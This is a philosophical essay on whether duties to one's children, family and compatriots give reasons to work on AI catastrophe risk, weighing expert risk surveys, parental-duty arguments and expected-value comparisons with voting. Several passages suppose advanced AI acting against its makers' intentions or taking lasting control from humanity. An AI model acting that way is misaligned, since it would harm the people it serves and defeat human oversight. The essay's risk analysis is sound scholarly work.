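# Special obligations and partiality as reasons to prioritise AI risk

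## What are special obligations, and how could they bear on AI risk?

A special obligation is a duty that a person owes to particular people because of a relationship, a role, a promise or something she has done. A father owes his daughter care that he does not owe the girl next door, and a borrower owes money only to her creditor. Philosophers contrast such duties with natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone simply as persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* gives the example of a drinker at a bar whose glass someone has poisoned. Anyone sitting beside her who knows about the poison has a natural duty to warn her, and sitting there only puts that person in a position to help. A promise, by contrast, creates a duty that would not otherwise exist.

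Many AI researchers take seriously the possibility that advanced AI could kill vast numbers of people or permanently take control from humanity. The best-known arguments for reducing that risk give everyone's welfare equal weight, and several rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. Someone who thinks mainly about her own children or her own town may find neither idea compelling. She may still have strong reasons to care, since her children and her town would suffer the same catastrophe as everyone else. Whether those reasons amount to a duty depends on what special obligations are and where they come from.

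### Partiality and agent-relative reasons

Partiality means giving more weight to the interests of people one has some relationship with. It can be permitted or required. In 1982 the moral philosopher Samuel Scheffler defended the weaker idea, that people have a prerogative to depart, in some contexts, from what would be best impartially. Suppose a mother has a few free hours a week, and a malaria charity could do more good with them than an AI safety group could. If partiality is only permitted, she may work on AI safety for her son's sake, but she doesn't have to. If it is required, and her hours would make a real difference to his safety, she fails him by ignoring the danger.

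The reasons behind special obligations are agent-relative, meaning that a full statement of them refers back to the person who has them. Suppose Ruth's son Sam is in pain. His pain gives anyone who could relieve it, such as a doctor with the right medicine, an agent-neutral reason to do so. Ruth has a further reason, that Sam is her son, which the doctor lacks.

Both kinds of reason can favour the same act, and with AI they plausibly do. Everyone has an agent-neutral reason to make a global catastrophe less likely, and Ruth has a further reason because Sam would be among the victims. Ruth cannot lower the risk of extinction for her own household alone, which weakens what Scheffler calls the distributive objection, that special obligations give extra benefits to insiders when outsiders may need them more. The objection still has some force, because Ruth could use the hours she spends on AI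 to help people who may be much worse off than Sam.

### Where do the duties come from?

Reductionists think duties to friends and family are applications of general principles, such as keeping one's word, returning benefits or (in Robert Goodin's version) protecting the vulnerable. Non-reductionists think we owe things to friends because they are our friends. Reductionism has become the minority position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the main argument against it is that people who look after a friend rarely have a general principle in mind.

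Voluntarists trace every special obligation to a commitment the person chose to make. This accounts for promises and contracts, and for friendship too if many small choices over time can add up to a commitment. Obligations to family and country are harder to explain this way, because nobody chooses their parents or place of birth. John Locke argued that people have duties to their own government because they tacitly consent to it by enjoying its protection. A. John Simmons replied that remaining in a country counts as consent only when people know that the situation calls for consent and can respond without extraordinary hardship, conditions that life in a modern state arguably doesn't meet.

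Parents' obligations might instead come from causing their child to exist. David Archard argues that people who do this incur an obligation to ensure that someone cares for the child adequately, which they can meet by finding good adoptive parents. It is hard to specify which causes count. A landlord who rents a couple the flat where they conceive has contributed to the child's existence, but surely owes the child nothing. If causing something can create duties, a company that builds a dangerous AI system might also owe protection to everyone it endangers.

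Scheffler's later account, from 1997, starts with relationships that people have reason to value for their own sake. Valuing a friendship in this way partly means seeing it as a source of reasons to do things for the friend, so someone with good reason to value the friendship has good reason to see herself as having obligations. Niko Kolodny and Diane Jeske are also non-reductionists. Kolodny wrote in 2003 on love as the valuing of a relationship, while Jeske drops the appeal to value and holds that the relationship itself is enough to create obligations.

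Scheffler's argument may generate duties too easily. If the neighbours enrol a woman in their excellent reading group without asking her, she has some reason to value membership, but she breaks no obligation by staying at home. Accounts based on relationships also seem to misidentify the reason for helping. Someone who pulls a friend out of a river does it for the friend, not to preserve the friendship. This objection is stronger against a view drawn from Bernard Williams, on which relationships create reasons because they are among a person's own central projects. Few philosophers now defend that view.

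On Simon Keller's view, special obligations come from the person to whom they are owed. A daughter has reason to help her mother because of her mother's worth as a person, or because of the trouble her mother is in. This view has to explain why the daughter owes her mother more than she owes a stranger, who is worth just as much. A promising reply is that relationships strengthen reasons we already have. A stranger's need also gives the daughter a reason to help, but being someone's daughter makes the same sort of reason stronger, sometimes strong enough to become an obligation. This suits AI risk fairly well, since AI poses the same danger to one's own child as to everyone else's.

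The accounts agree about some relationships and come apart over others:

| Ground of the duty | Children | Friends | Community and compatriots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Binds those who accepted the role of parent | Grows out of choices made over time | Little, unless a member signed up or took office |
| Causal responsibility | Strong, though others may do the caring | None from friendship alone | Only towards people whom one's own acts endanger |
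| Value of the relationship | Strong in almost any family | Strong if the friendship is worth having | Depends on whether membership is worth valuing for itself |
| One's own projects | Strong for a devoted parent, weak for an indifferent one | Strong for close friends | Weak for most people, strong for the committed |
| Worth of the individual | Every child matters equally; parenthood intensifies the reason | Friendship intensifies the reason | Foreigners matter equally, unless citizenship intensifies too |

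Whether people have special obligations to their compatriots is a hard question. Ronald Dworkin thought a community can bind members who never chose it, provided they regard their responsibilities as special and personal and as expressing an equal concern for all members. But a white supremacist organisation could meet those conditions. David Miller's view therefore seems more defensible, because he accepts special obligations only where a relationship is valuable in itself and does not inherently involve injustice. Paul Gomberg rejects partiality to compatriots altogether and compares it with racism.

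None of these philosophers says how much special obligations should count against other duties. Most defenders of special obligations think that duties to strangers or to other relatives can outweigh them, and W. D. Ross, who listed many such duties, gave no rule for weighing them. So an argument that parents owe their children some effort to reduce AI risk would not by itself show that AI risk should come first.

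### Impartial totals, future people and living people

Impartial aggregation avoids the weighing problem by adding up everyone's gains and losses at equal weight and choosing the largest total. It can still support giving priority to family and friends, but only when doing so produces the most good overall. Henry Sidgwick argued that natural affection steers people towards doing good for a small circle, and that suppressing it would leave little from which a wider benevolence could grow. But if a friend would gain ten units of good and a stranger eleven, and nothing else is at stake, impartial aggregation requires helping the stranger.

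Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that it should be *the* key priority. William MacAskill, one of longtermism's main proponents, gave these definitions in a reply to Scott Alexander's Effective Altruism Forum post *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). On a person-affecting view, only benefits and harms to particular people count, usually people already alive. Extinction would then be terrible because it would kill billions of people, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse.

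Alexander imagines a choice that separates these views. One option lifts a billion people out of poverty for certain. The other has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. Suppose poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Each option is then worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only the welfare of people alive now should be indifferent. A longtermist prefers to prevent the war, because of all the people who would otherwise never exist.

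Which option special obligations favour depends on who is choosing, a point Alexander does not discuss. Poverty relief does nothing for a comfortable parent's children, while war prevention raises each child's chance of survival by one percentage point. For a parent whose family is among the poor billion, poverty relief is worth a tenth of a life to each child and war prevention a hundredth, so her duties to her family favour poverty relief by ten to one. Any claim that family duty makes AI risk a priority will likewise hold more for some families than for others.

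### Four arguments that people run together

At least four different arguments end in the conclusion that people should work to reduce AI risk:

- **The far future.** A catastrophe would prevent a vast number of future lives. This needs longtermism, or something close to it.
- **Equal concern for everyone alive.** A catastrophe could kill billions of people, each of whom counts the same. This needs impartial aggregation and no view about future people.
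- **Self-interest.** A catastrophe could kill me. A very old person has less to fear here than a student.
- **Duties to one's own.** A catastrophe could kill people whom I have a particular duty to protect. Someone without relatives, friends or a community has no such reason, however much she cares about humanity.

In 2022 several writers were trying to make the case for prioritising AI risk without the far-future argument, and they tended to mix the other three reasons. Alexander told readers under about fifty that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals diverge from human ones, "might kill you and everyone you know", which appeals to both self-interest and concern for one's own. Later in the post he appealed to impartial concern for everyone alive now. He valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse at 7,000 lives, which he thought would cost about $30 million to save through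 highly cost-effective charities.

That July a pseudonymous poster, a man of 23 living in Britain, argued that AI was the most likely cause of his death if he died young. He combined a published forecast of when advanced AI would arrive, a 7.9% estimate of catastrophe if it did, and British mortality tables. He calculated a 3.7% chance of dying from AI by 2052 and a 5.3% chance of dying from natural causes, so if he did die within thirty years, there was a 41% chance (3.7 out of 9.0) that AI would be the cause. A commenter objected that this statistic should not sway anyone. Anyone who dies young has probably died of something that kills young people, such as a bus accident, and the commenter saw that as no reason to worry more about buses than about Alzheimer's disease. The poster largely accepted the point. He had already conceded that self-interest could not justify working on AI risk,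 because one person's effort barely changes the risk. He had used a statistic about himself to convey that AI threatened his loved ones and community, and that it threatened most people alive, which are two quite different moral arguments.

Newer forecasts have replaced the ones both posts relied on. Mixing the arguments still matters, because they can support opposite actions. MacAskill warned in his reply that people who care only about the present generation might decide that AI's benefits outweigh its danger and want it sooner. Loyalty to compatriots can seem to favour racing a rival nation to build it.

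### What counts as an AI catastrophe, and how likely is it?

In an AI catastrophe, advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Loss of control might leave one's relatives alive, so a duty to protect them from it would have to cover their freedom and prospects as well as their survival. Researchers in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) discuss routes to catastrophe that include engineered pathogens, nuclear war and systems that act against their makers' intentions.

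Surveys define an AI catastrophe in very different ways. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, asked in late spring 2026 about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. The paper's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A large enough financial crash would qualify, so these estimates are a poor guide to the chance of extinction.

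The broadest recent estimate comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the latest round, and the figures here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. In its general question, it asked for the probability that future advances in AI would bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

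A year earlier the general question had produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The doubled median looks like a sharp rise in alarm, but the mean moved by only about two points, and the medians for the 2023 versions were already either 5% or 10%, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains. The spread is more striking than the trend. Individual answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 100%, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes. (The 10% in that title is the answer of language models to the same question, and should not pass for expert opinion.)

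The sample may also be unrepresentative. About one invited researcher in ten replied, and AI Impacts thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used to compile its list. Some of those insiders are considerably more worried. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10% in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% in a series of interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviewers found their subjects through personal contacts and admit that the group is not representative. Other insiders are scornful. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade,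 a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told CityNews that the doomsday arguments are science fiction that helps the laboratories recruit.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities. They think it treats respondents as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. Their own survey, from mid-2024, asked researchers an open question about what worried them most and received 4,260 usable responses. Only 3% named existential risk, while the most common answer, malicious use, came from 10.6%. This result is compatible with AI Impacts' numbers, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about something more immediate. But it counts against citing those numbers as proof that the field is preoccupied with extinction.

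For duties to living people, the surveys' time limits matter as much as their averages. AI Impacts' general question has no deadline, so a 10% answer may include catastrophes that happen long after today's children have died. Another version covers only the next hundred years, which is much closer to what a parent needs to know. Its median answer in 2023 was also 5% or 10%.

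## Do parents owe it to their children to reduce AI risk?

Almost every account of special obligations agrees that parents owe their children protection, so parents are the natural place to start. The argument from that duty to AI risk has four premises:

1. Parents must protect their children's basic interests, such as health, close relationships and the ability to run their own lives.
2. This duty includes protecting the background conditions that their children will need as adults.
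3. Advanced AI threatens those conditions.
4. Parents can help to reduce the threat at reasonable cost.

If all four premises are true, parents seem to owe it to their children to help reduce AI risk. The most developed argument of this kind is about climate change. In *Do Parents Have a Special Duty to Mitigate Climate Change?* (2017), the political philosopher Elizabeth Cripps defends the first two premises and considers climate versions of the others. She argues that the conclusion mostly doesn't follow, because many parents could keep their own children safe without protecting anyone else's. She still thinks parents should act on climate change, but for less obvious reasons. Whether her objection also defeats the argument about AI depends on which AI harm a parent has in mind.

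### Does the duty reach into adulthood?

Few people doubt that parents must meet a child's needs and prepare her for an independent life. Cripps argues that anyone who accepts this must also accept that parents have a duty to preserve the conditions for a decent adult life. A parent who gives a starving child hugs and bedtime stories when she could give food makes a mockery of care, and so does a parent who educates her son for an adulthood of hunger or disease that she could have helped to prevent.

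Cripps thinks that someone who takes on a child makes a wide commitment to making that child's life go well, and that what this requires changes with the circumstances. A narrower commitment can require less. If Joe has promised to play tennis with Sam, and Sam's bicycle breaks on the way to the court, Joe needn't drive over to fetch him. But if the tennis was part of a wider commitment to help Sam turn his life around, perhaps Joe should. The argument therefore doesn't rely on a general rule that people must supply whatever turns out to be necessary for fulfilling their duties. On the rival view, parents have duties because they caused the child to exist, so they must protect her from the harms this exposes her to, including some that arrive decades later.

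Two medical cases support the point. Parents should vaccinate their children against a dangerous childhood disease if it is common. They should also give a six-year-old a harmless drug if she is likely to get a dangerous disease at age 40 without it, even though she won't benefit until middle age.

I think these cases settle the question of timing, so the second premise looks sound. They show less about AI, because in them the disease is likely, and the drug works, has no side effects and can be given by the parent herself. The difficulties are that the threat from AI is less certain, and that a parent's remedies are also uncertain and depend on other people.

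### Can parents protect their own children privately?

Cripps rejects one version of the argument, which she calls the Children's Interests Argument. According to this argument, climate change threatens health, life and community within the lifetimes of today's children, and parents must protect those interests, so they must organise to limit climate change. Cripps adds that a serious risk nobody can avoid alone is bad for people even if the harm never comes, because they have to live with the insecurity.

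She objects that parents can often meet this duty more directly. Cuts in emissions take decades to take effect. The climate assessments she relied on suggested that adaptation could keep serious health risks in Europe and North America at a medium level or below until well into the second half of the century. Some governments may already be adapting enough. Where they aren't, very rich parents can pay for their children to live somewhere safer. The duty to protect one's own children therefore sometimes requires parents to campaign for local or national adaptation, but it doesn't by itself require most of them to fight climate change globally.

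Cripps has since become more pessimistic about private protection. In an interview about her book *Parenting on Earth* (Virgi 2023), she says that "we can no longer protect our own children individually", and mentions antibiotic resistance and pandemics alongside climate change. But she gives no new argument there against her earlier objection, so it still needs an answer.

Private shelter can't protect a child from human extinction, almost by definition, but a rich parent's money might sometimes lower her own child's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, a remote house with a year's food would help, provided the outbreak ended before the food ran out. Shelter would do very little against a lasting danger, such as AI systems that had taken control for good, because the child would come out into a world that they still ran.

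So the private-protection objection largely fails for extinction and for a lasting loss of human control. Cripps comes close to this point in a footnote on runaway climate change, which would be faster and far worse than the warming that scientists think likely. She writes that if parents must insure their children even against fairly small risks of catastrophe, the duty to act together would follow. She says the idea has potential but doesn't pursue it. The insurance argument fits AI risk better than it fits ordinary climate change.

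The objection is much stronger against other AI harms. A parent with savings can support a grown-up daughter who loses her job or pay for her to retrain, buy a generator for power cuts, and absorb a loss to online fraud. These are also the harms forecasters expect most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Forecasters most often named critical-infrastructure errors and cyberattacks as the causes. The same experts expected Americans to report about $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progressed rapidly, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

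Political harms fall in between. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. A wealthy family could emigrate if it had a free country to move to.

The parental argument is therefore strongest for the worst outcomes, which are also the least likely, and weakest for the disruption that most children will probably see. A poorer parent who can't shield her son from mass unemployment has to rely on collective protection against that too, so her duty covers more of the danger, though she can also do less about it.

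### The Just World Argument

Suppose a parent can shield her daughter from everything short of extinction. Cripps thinks the parent may still owe her more, because of what it is like to live comfortably while others lack the minimum for a decent life. People have reasons that come from their own interests, their relationships and the suffering of strangers. In a radically unjust world these reasons constantly conflict, since someone with money and time could always do more for people in desperate need. Some people find this agonising, and a parent should assume that her child might be one of them. So, on the Just World Argument, parents owe it to their children to spare them that conflict if they reasonably can.

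Applied to AI, Cripps's argument would cover some harms that a rich family could escape. If automation destroyed livelihoods across poor countries while a few families owned the machines, the children of those families would inherit the conflict Cripps describes. Her argument would not cover ordinary redundancies in a country with decent unemployment benefits, because it concerns a widespread failure to secure even the minimum.

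The argument oddly counts the suffering of the poor through its effect on a rich child's conscience. Cripps does think the poor matter in their own right. She holds that parents have a general duty to prevent such suffering as well as a special one, which makes them "doubly required" to act. I think a bigger problem is that the world is already radically unjust, so the same reasoning implies that parents should fight poverty today and gives them no reason to prioritise AI risk over malaria. It also provides no additional reason to prevent extinction, since nobody would be left to feel the conflict. Her remaining arguments, about grandchildren and later descendants, have their own complications.

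### How does the risk compare with ordinary dangers?

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 5% chance of killing a particular five-year-old within twenty years. Nobody has measured this risk, and similar figures in surveys mostly concern humanity as a whole.

The ordinary risk is much better known. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, calculate how many of 100,000 newborns would reach each age if the death rates of 2024 never changed. Of those babies, 99,344 would reach age five and 98,541 would reach 25. About 0.81% of five-year-olds would therefore die in between, and the assumed AI risk is about six times as large. Their figures also allow the same calculation for particular groups (the last three rows exclude Hispanic children):

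| Group | Chance of dying between 5 and 25 | Assumed 5% AI risk, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All children | 0.81% | 6.2 |
| Girls | 0.49% | 10 |
| Boys | 1.11% | 4.5 |
| Asian girls | 0.27% | 18 |
| Black boys | 2.19% | 2.3 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native boys | 2.61% | 1.9 |

The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses 2023 death rates, gives slightly higher risks of 1.25% for boys and 0.54% for girls.

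Differences between groups matter when the duty is to one's own child. The same AI risk is eighteen times the ordinary danger for one child but less than twice the ordinary danger for another, whose parents may reasonably worry more about immediate dangers.

A 5% risk of death is also a strong assumption. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5% if AI progresses rapidly and 1% if it progresses slowly. But most people might survive such a catastrophe. If it killed exactly a tenth of humanity at random, a 5% chance of it would give each child a 0.5% chance of dying from it. A five-year-old's ordinary risk of dying before 30, roughly the same period, is 1.3%. So even with rapid progress, the catastrophe would have to kill more than about a quarter of humanity for AI to be the larger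 danger to her. With slow progress, AI would be the smaller danger even if the catastrophe killed everyone.

I don't think this means parents can ignore AI. An American child has only about a one in 1,600 chance of dying between the ages of five and ten, and parents still go to a lot of trouble to reduce it. A risk doesn't have to be the largest one before parents should act on it. Whether they should depends on how much they can reduce it and what they would have to give up to do so. One parent has very little effect on AI risk, and far more on whether her son wears a seat belt.

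### What if nobody knows the odds?

Expert estimates vary so much that both worried and relaxed parents can find an expert who agrees with them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) relays a news report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. People who seek out discussions of the subject tend to be much more worried than AI researchers as a whole. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, an audience at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the event, although they were asked a slightly different question from the researchers.

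Some critics think the researchers' estimates are too high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its questions about extinction, and describes a worry that speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The four wordings AI Impacts used in 2023 all got similar answers, so one badly written question is unlikely to have produced the result. But asking about extinction at all might still make people think it more likely.

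Parents have to decide how cautious to be even though the estimates of the risk are this poor. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, compares the situation with a disagreement between two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction and that the conservative course was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio argues that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but that people who have to make decisions should take precautions before the evidence is in.

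Parents seem right to take precautions without proof of harm, as they do when they lock the medicine cupboard. Bengio sometimes goes further. In a podcast summary, Robert Wiblin quotes him as saying that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong is unacceptable. Parents can't live by that rule, because an American boy already has a slightly more than 1% chance of dying between the ages of five and 25, and his parents would be wrong to keep him indoors until he is 25. Uncertainty about AI reduces how much effort parents owe, but I expect a small, credible risk of catastrophe to justify some effort.

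Uncertainty about AI risk also affects which parents we can blame for not acting on it. Cripps excuses parents who have no real access to accurate information about climate change, but thinks they are few, because that information has been widely available since at least 1990. With AI, a parent could read everything available and still reasonably conclude that the risk is tiny. If she turns out to be mistaken, she hasn't obviously wronged her child.

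### How much can a parent be expected to give up?

Under the duty that Cripps defends, no parent has to bear an unreasonable burden, either in getting others to cooperate or in doing her part once they do. This exempts very poor parents and those who care for seriously ill relatives. Cripps leaves "unreasonable" undefined, though she suspects that parents must accept heavier burdens for their children than people must accept for strangers. She also notes a concern that the work would fall mainly on mothers.

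She also warns against becoming like Mrs Jellyby, the character in Dickens's *Bleak House* who neglects her own children for a distant good cause. A campaigner who spent every evening on AI policy for her daughter's sake, and never saw her, would be failing the person she meant to help.

Affluent parents can usually give a lot to reduce AI risk before their own children lose anything important. In *Parenting on Earth*, Cripps complains that parents in rich countries see good parenting as spending on their own children, including on cars, expensive parties and luxury holidays. If a family gave some of this money to AI safety work instead, its children would lose very little.

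The total burden of reducing AI risk is harder to estimate than that of tackling climate change. In 2017 Cripps could cite an estimate that cutting emissions and building resilient infrastructure would take 1–2% of GDP. Much of the burden of reducing AI risk might come from slower AI development, which could harm the people a parent is trying to protect if sick relatives had to wait longer for new treatments.

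### Isn't this the government's job?

Cripps can accept the common view that governments should regulate dangerous technology and AI companies should make their products safe. Monash Lens' *What makes a good parent?*, a review of her book, describes a child scooting towards a large hole in the pavement. The council should have filled the hole, but no decent parent would let the child fall in because the repair was someone else's responsibility.

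Parents have less to do when institutions do their part. Cripps says that if schools offer free vaccination, a parent need only let her child take part, but otherwise she must pay for it privately or work with other parents to change the system. Cripps thinks that even if the main duty belongs to the state, it passes to citizens when the state fails, and that parents have a special reason to persist when other citizens give up.

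The analogy with the hole is imperfect, because a parent can grab the scooter but can't stop a company from training an AI model. She can press the state to act, as she could press the council about the hole. So in the case of AI, the state's responsibility shapes what parents owe, and for most of them the duty will consist of political acts such as voting, writing to representatives and supporting campaigns.

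Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave only a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This is a crude measure of whether governments are doing enough, since regulators could make AI safer without blocking a release. But it gives parents little reason to assume that governments are dealing with the risk. Cripps told Virgi that white middle-class parents are only now discovering that their governments may not protect their children, something parents in marginalised communities have known for generations.

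### Children and grandchildren as a stated reason

Bengio has often mentioned his family when explaining why he changed his mind about AI. In a 2023 post, he wrote that his 20-month-old grandson was "very present in my thoughts and emotions". He said he couldn't ignore his empathy for the boy and "for the multitudes" whose lives AI might damage or destroy, giving a partial and an impartial reason in the same sentence. In a transcript published by The Singju Post, he recalled worrying about what would happen to his children in ten or twenty years, and how he moved from anxiety to action.

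He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns about losing control of advanced AI. He understood the argument intellectually but still thought AI research was on a good course. Then ChatGPT impressed him, and he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between five and twenty years. His grandson would be at most in his early twenties by the end of that period. It is hard to say how much of his change of mind came from the shorter estimate and how much from concern for his grandson.

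Bengio's own explanation is that researchers avoid thoughts that threaten their image of themselves as good people. He told Fortune (2026) that he had done the same, until it "exploded in my face thinking about my children, whether they would have a future". On this account, love for his family corrected a bias in favour of his own career. Cripps similarly told Virgi that she had studied climate justice long before she became a mother, but that her daughters made it real to her in an "almost visceral" way.

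Two people's accounts are too few to show how common this is. They suggest that children can make someone feel the force of an argument she already accepts, which is different from giving her a new duty. A childless colleague of Bengio's would have had the same impartial reasons to change course, but might have needed something else to make her act on them.

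## Does one person's effort do enough for a family to be owed?

The parental argument assumes that parents can help reduce the threat from AI without unreasonable sacrifice. For most parents this is the weakest premise, because one person's effort changes the risk so little. Someone who cares equally about all eight billion people alive can accept a tiny effect because so many people share it. A parent who asks only what she owes her family gives each child far more weight than she would give a stranger, but she counts the benefit to only a handful of people instead of billions.

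### Two children or eight billion people

Suppose, using invented figures, that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that every dollar contributes equally. A mother who gives $5,000 then lowers the chance by five in a billion. Multiplying this by the number of people she has in mind gives the expected number of lives saved, which is the average she would save over many repetitions of the gift.

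| Whom she counts | People | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her two children | 2 | 0.00000001 | $500 billion |
| Relatives and friends | 150 | 0.00000075 | $6.7 billion |
| Her town | 50,000 | 0.00025 | $20 million |
| All Americans | 340 million | 1.7 | $2,900 |
| Everyone alive | 8 billion | 40 | $125 |

Her two children would give her as much reason to donate as everyone alive does only if each child mattered to her as much as four billion strangers, and hardly anyone is that partial. Even if she cares a million times as much about each child as about a stranger, her children add the equivalent of only 0.01 lives to the 40, so almost all her reason to give still comes from the strangers.

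The problem is smaller when the group a person is loyal to is larger. Loyalty to 340 million compatriots could justify the gift fairly easily, which is why governments are in a very different position from parents.

The mother could also do much more for her children by spending $5,000 on them. Swimming lessons, a safer car or treatment for a depressed teenager might reduce a child's 0.81% risk of dying between five and 25. If one of these cut that risk by a thousandth, it would do about 1,600 times as much for the child's survival as the gift to AI safety. Even if AI safety work were a hundred times as effective as the example assumes, the precaution would do 16 times as much. Money spent on the children can also improve their lives.

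The strength of a mother's reason to give her $5,000 depends on how much the money would reduce AI risk. A mother who thinks extinction is 50% likely has no more reason to give than one who thinks it is 5% likely, unless her money would also reduce the risk by more.

### The comparison with voting

Voting raises a similar puzzle, because one vote almost never changes who wins. Yet Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2008), in *Vote for Charity's Sake*, estimated that voting for president in a battleground state such as Colorado or New Mexico may be equivalent to giving others $30,000 to $50,000 in expected value. Their argument, as Science News' *Counting how votes count* explains, is that as the population grows, the chance of casting the deciding vote falls but the payoff to the whole country rises.

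The philosopher Toby Ord later found a lower limit on that chance, which Gelman (2024) discusses in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. Ord assumes that the probability distribution over possible vote shares has a single peak. If the underdog also has a reasonable chance of winning, the chance that one vote decides the election can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. Voting is then worthwhile, roughly, when the better candidate's victory would be worth more to the average citizen than what the voter gives up by voting. The result is for elections with a single level, so it doesn't show that every vote for president is worthwhile. Gelman puts the chance of a tie in California at far below one in 20 million.

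Suppose a country has ten million citizens, all of whom vote, and electing the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of them. If one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result, its expected value is $1,000 to the country as a whole but only 0.04 cents to the voter's own family of four. Doubling the population would halve the chance of a decisive vote and double the number of people who benefit, so the vote's expected value to the country would stay the same. Its expected value to the family would halve, because the family would still have only four members.

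This helps explain what is right in a common complaint about voting. In *The Paradox of Voting*, Aaron Steelman advises people who want to do something constructive to spend the hour volunteering or visiting friends and family. He says that a single vote almost certainly won't affect anyone's well-being. That is a poor reason for a citizen who cares about millions of people to stay home, because a tiny chance of helping all of them can be worth a great deal. But if she votes only for her family's sake, visiting them would probably do them more good.

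Derek Parfit (1981) allowed that worrying about a one-in-a-million risk may be irrational when only one person could die. But he thought a nuclear engineer would be right to consider the same chance of killing a million people. The mother's gift changes each child's risk by five in a billion, which is 200 times smaller than the chance Parfit thought someone might ignore. He took tiny chances seriously because many people were at stake, and that reason doesn't apply if she considers only her family.

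Parfit's later book *Reasons and Persons* makes the related claim that people shouldn't ignore effects too slight for anyone to notice when they fall on large numbers of people. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with this claim but finds his main arguments highly questionable. The claim is again little help to a parent with two children. It also concerns tiny effects, whereas a gift to AI safety has a tiny chance of preventing an enormous harm.

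### Can parents owe it together?

A commenter on Gelman's post objected that he was comparing the wrong alternatives. The commenter argued that if all rational people stayed home because one vote hardly matters, they would all be worse off, so rational people should vote. Parents might likewise ask what they can do together.

Cripps argues that several people can share a duty to organise for an end that none of them can secure alone. She imagines several fathers who live with their children for years in a place without schools. No father knows enough to educate his child by himself, but together they could educate all the children. If the others refused to cooperate, each father would have an excuse, because nobody can owe the impossible. But since cooperation is an option, he has to try to secure it before he can use that excuse. Each father still owes this to his own child, rather than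 all the fathers owing it to all the children.

Pooling parents' efforts makes a large difference for AI too. Suppose a million parents give $5,000 each, and each dollar has the same effect as in the example. Their $5 billion would lower the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. Each child's chance of dying would fall by one in 200, which is more than half of an American child's ordinary risk of dying between five and 25. Many parents would think this well worth $5,000.

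But any one of these parents could keep her money, and her children would be almost exactly as safe. The stranded fathers differ because if the only one who knows mathematics refuses to teach it, no child learns any, and the others can refuse to teach his son in return. A million parents can't watch one another like this, and nobody makes a gift conditional on what one particular mother does. The shared duty removes her excuse that she can't protect her children alone, but she can still say that her own contribution makes almost no difference to them.

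A parent might be treating other parents unfairly if she benefits from their efforts to protect her children without contributing. That gives her a reason to contribute, but the reason concerns what she owes the other parents. Cripps thinks the urgent needs of victims may outweigh worries about free-riding, especially when each parent's own child is among those at risk. If free-riding would make a voluntary scheme fail, she suggests that parents promote political change instead. A tax or a safety law could bind everyone, and parents have a strong shared interest in one. But one more campaigner rarely determines whether such a measure passes, so campaigning for it raises the original problem again.

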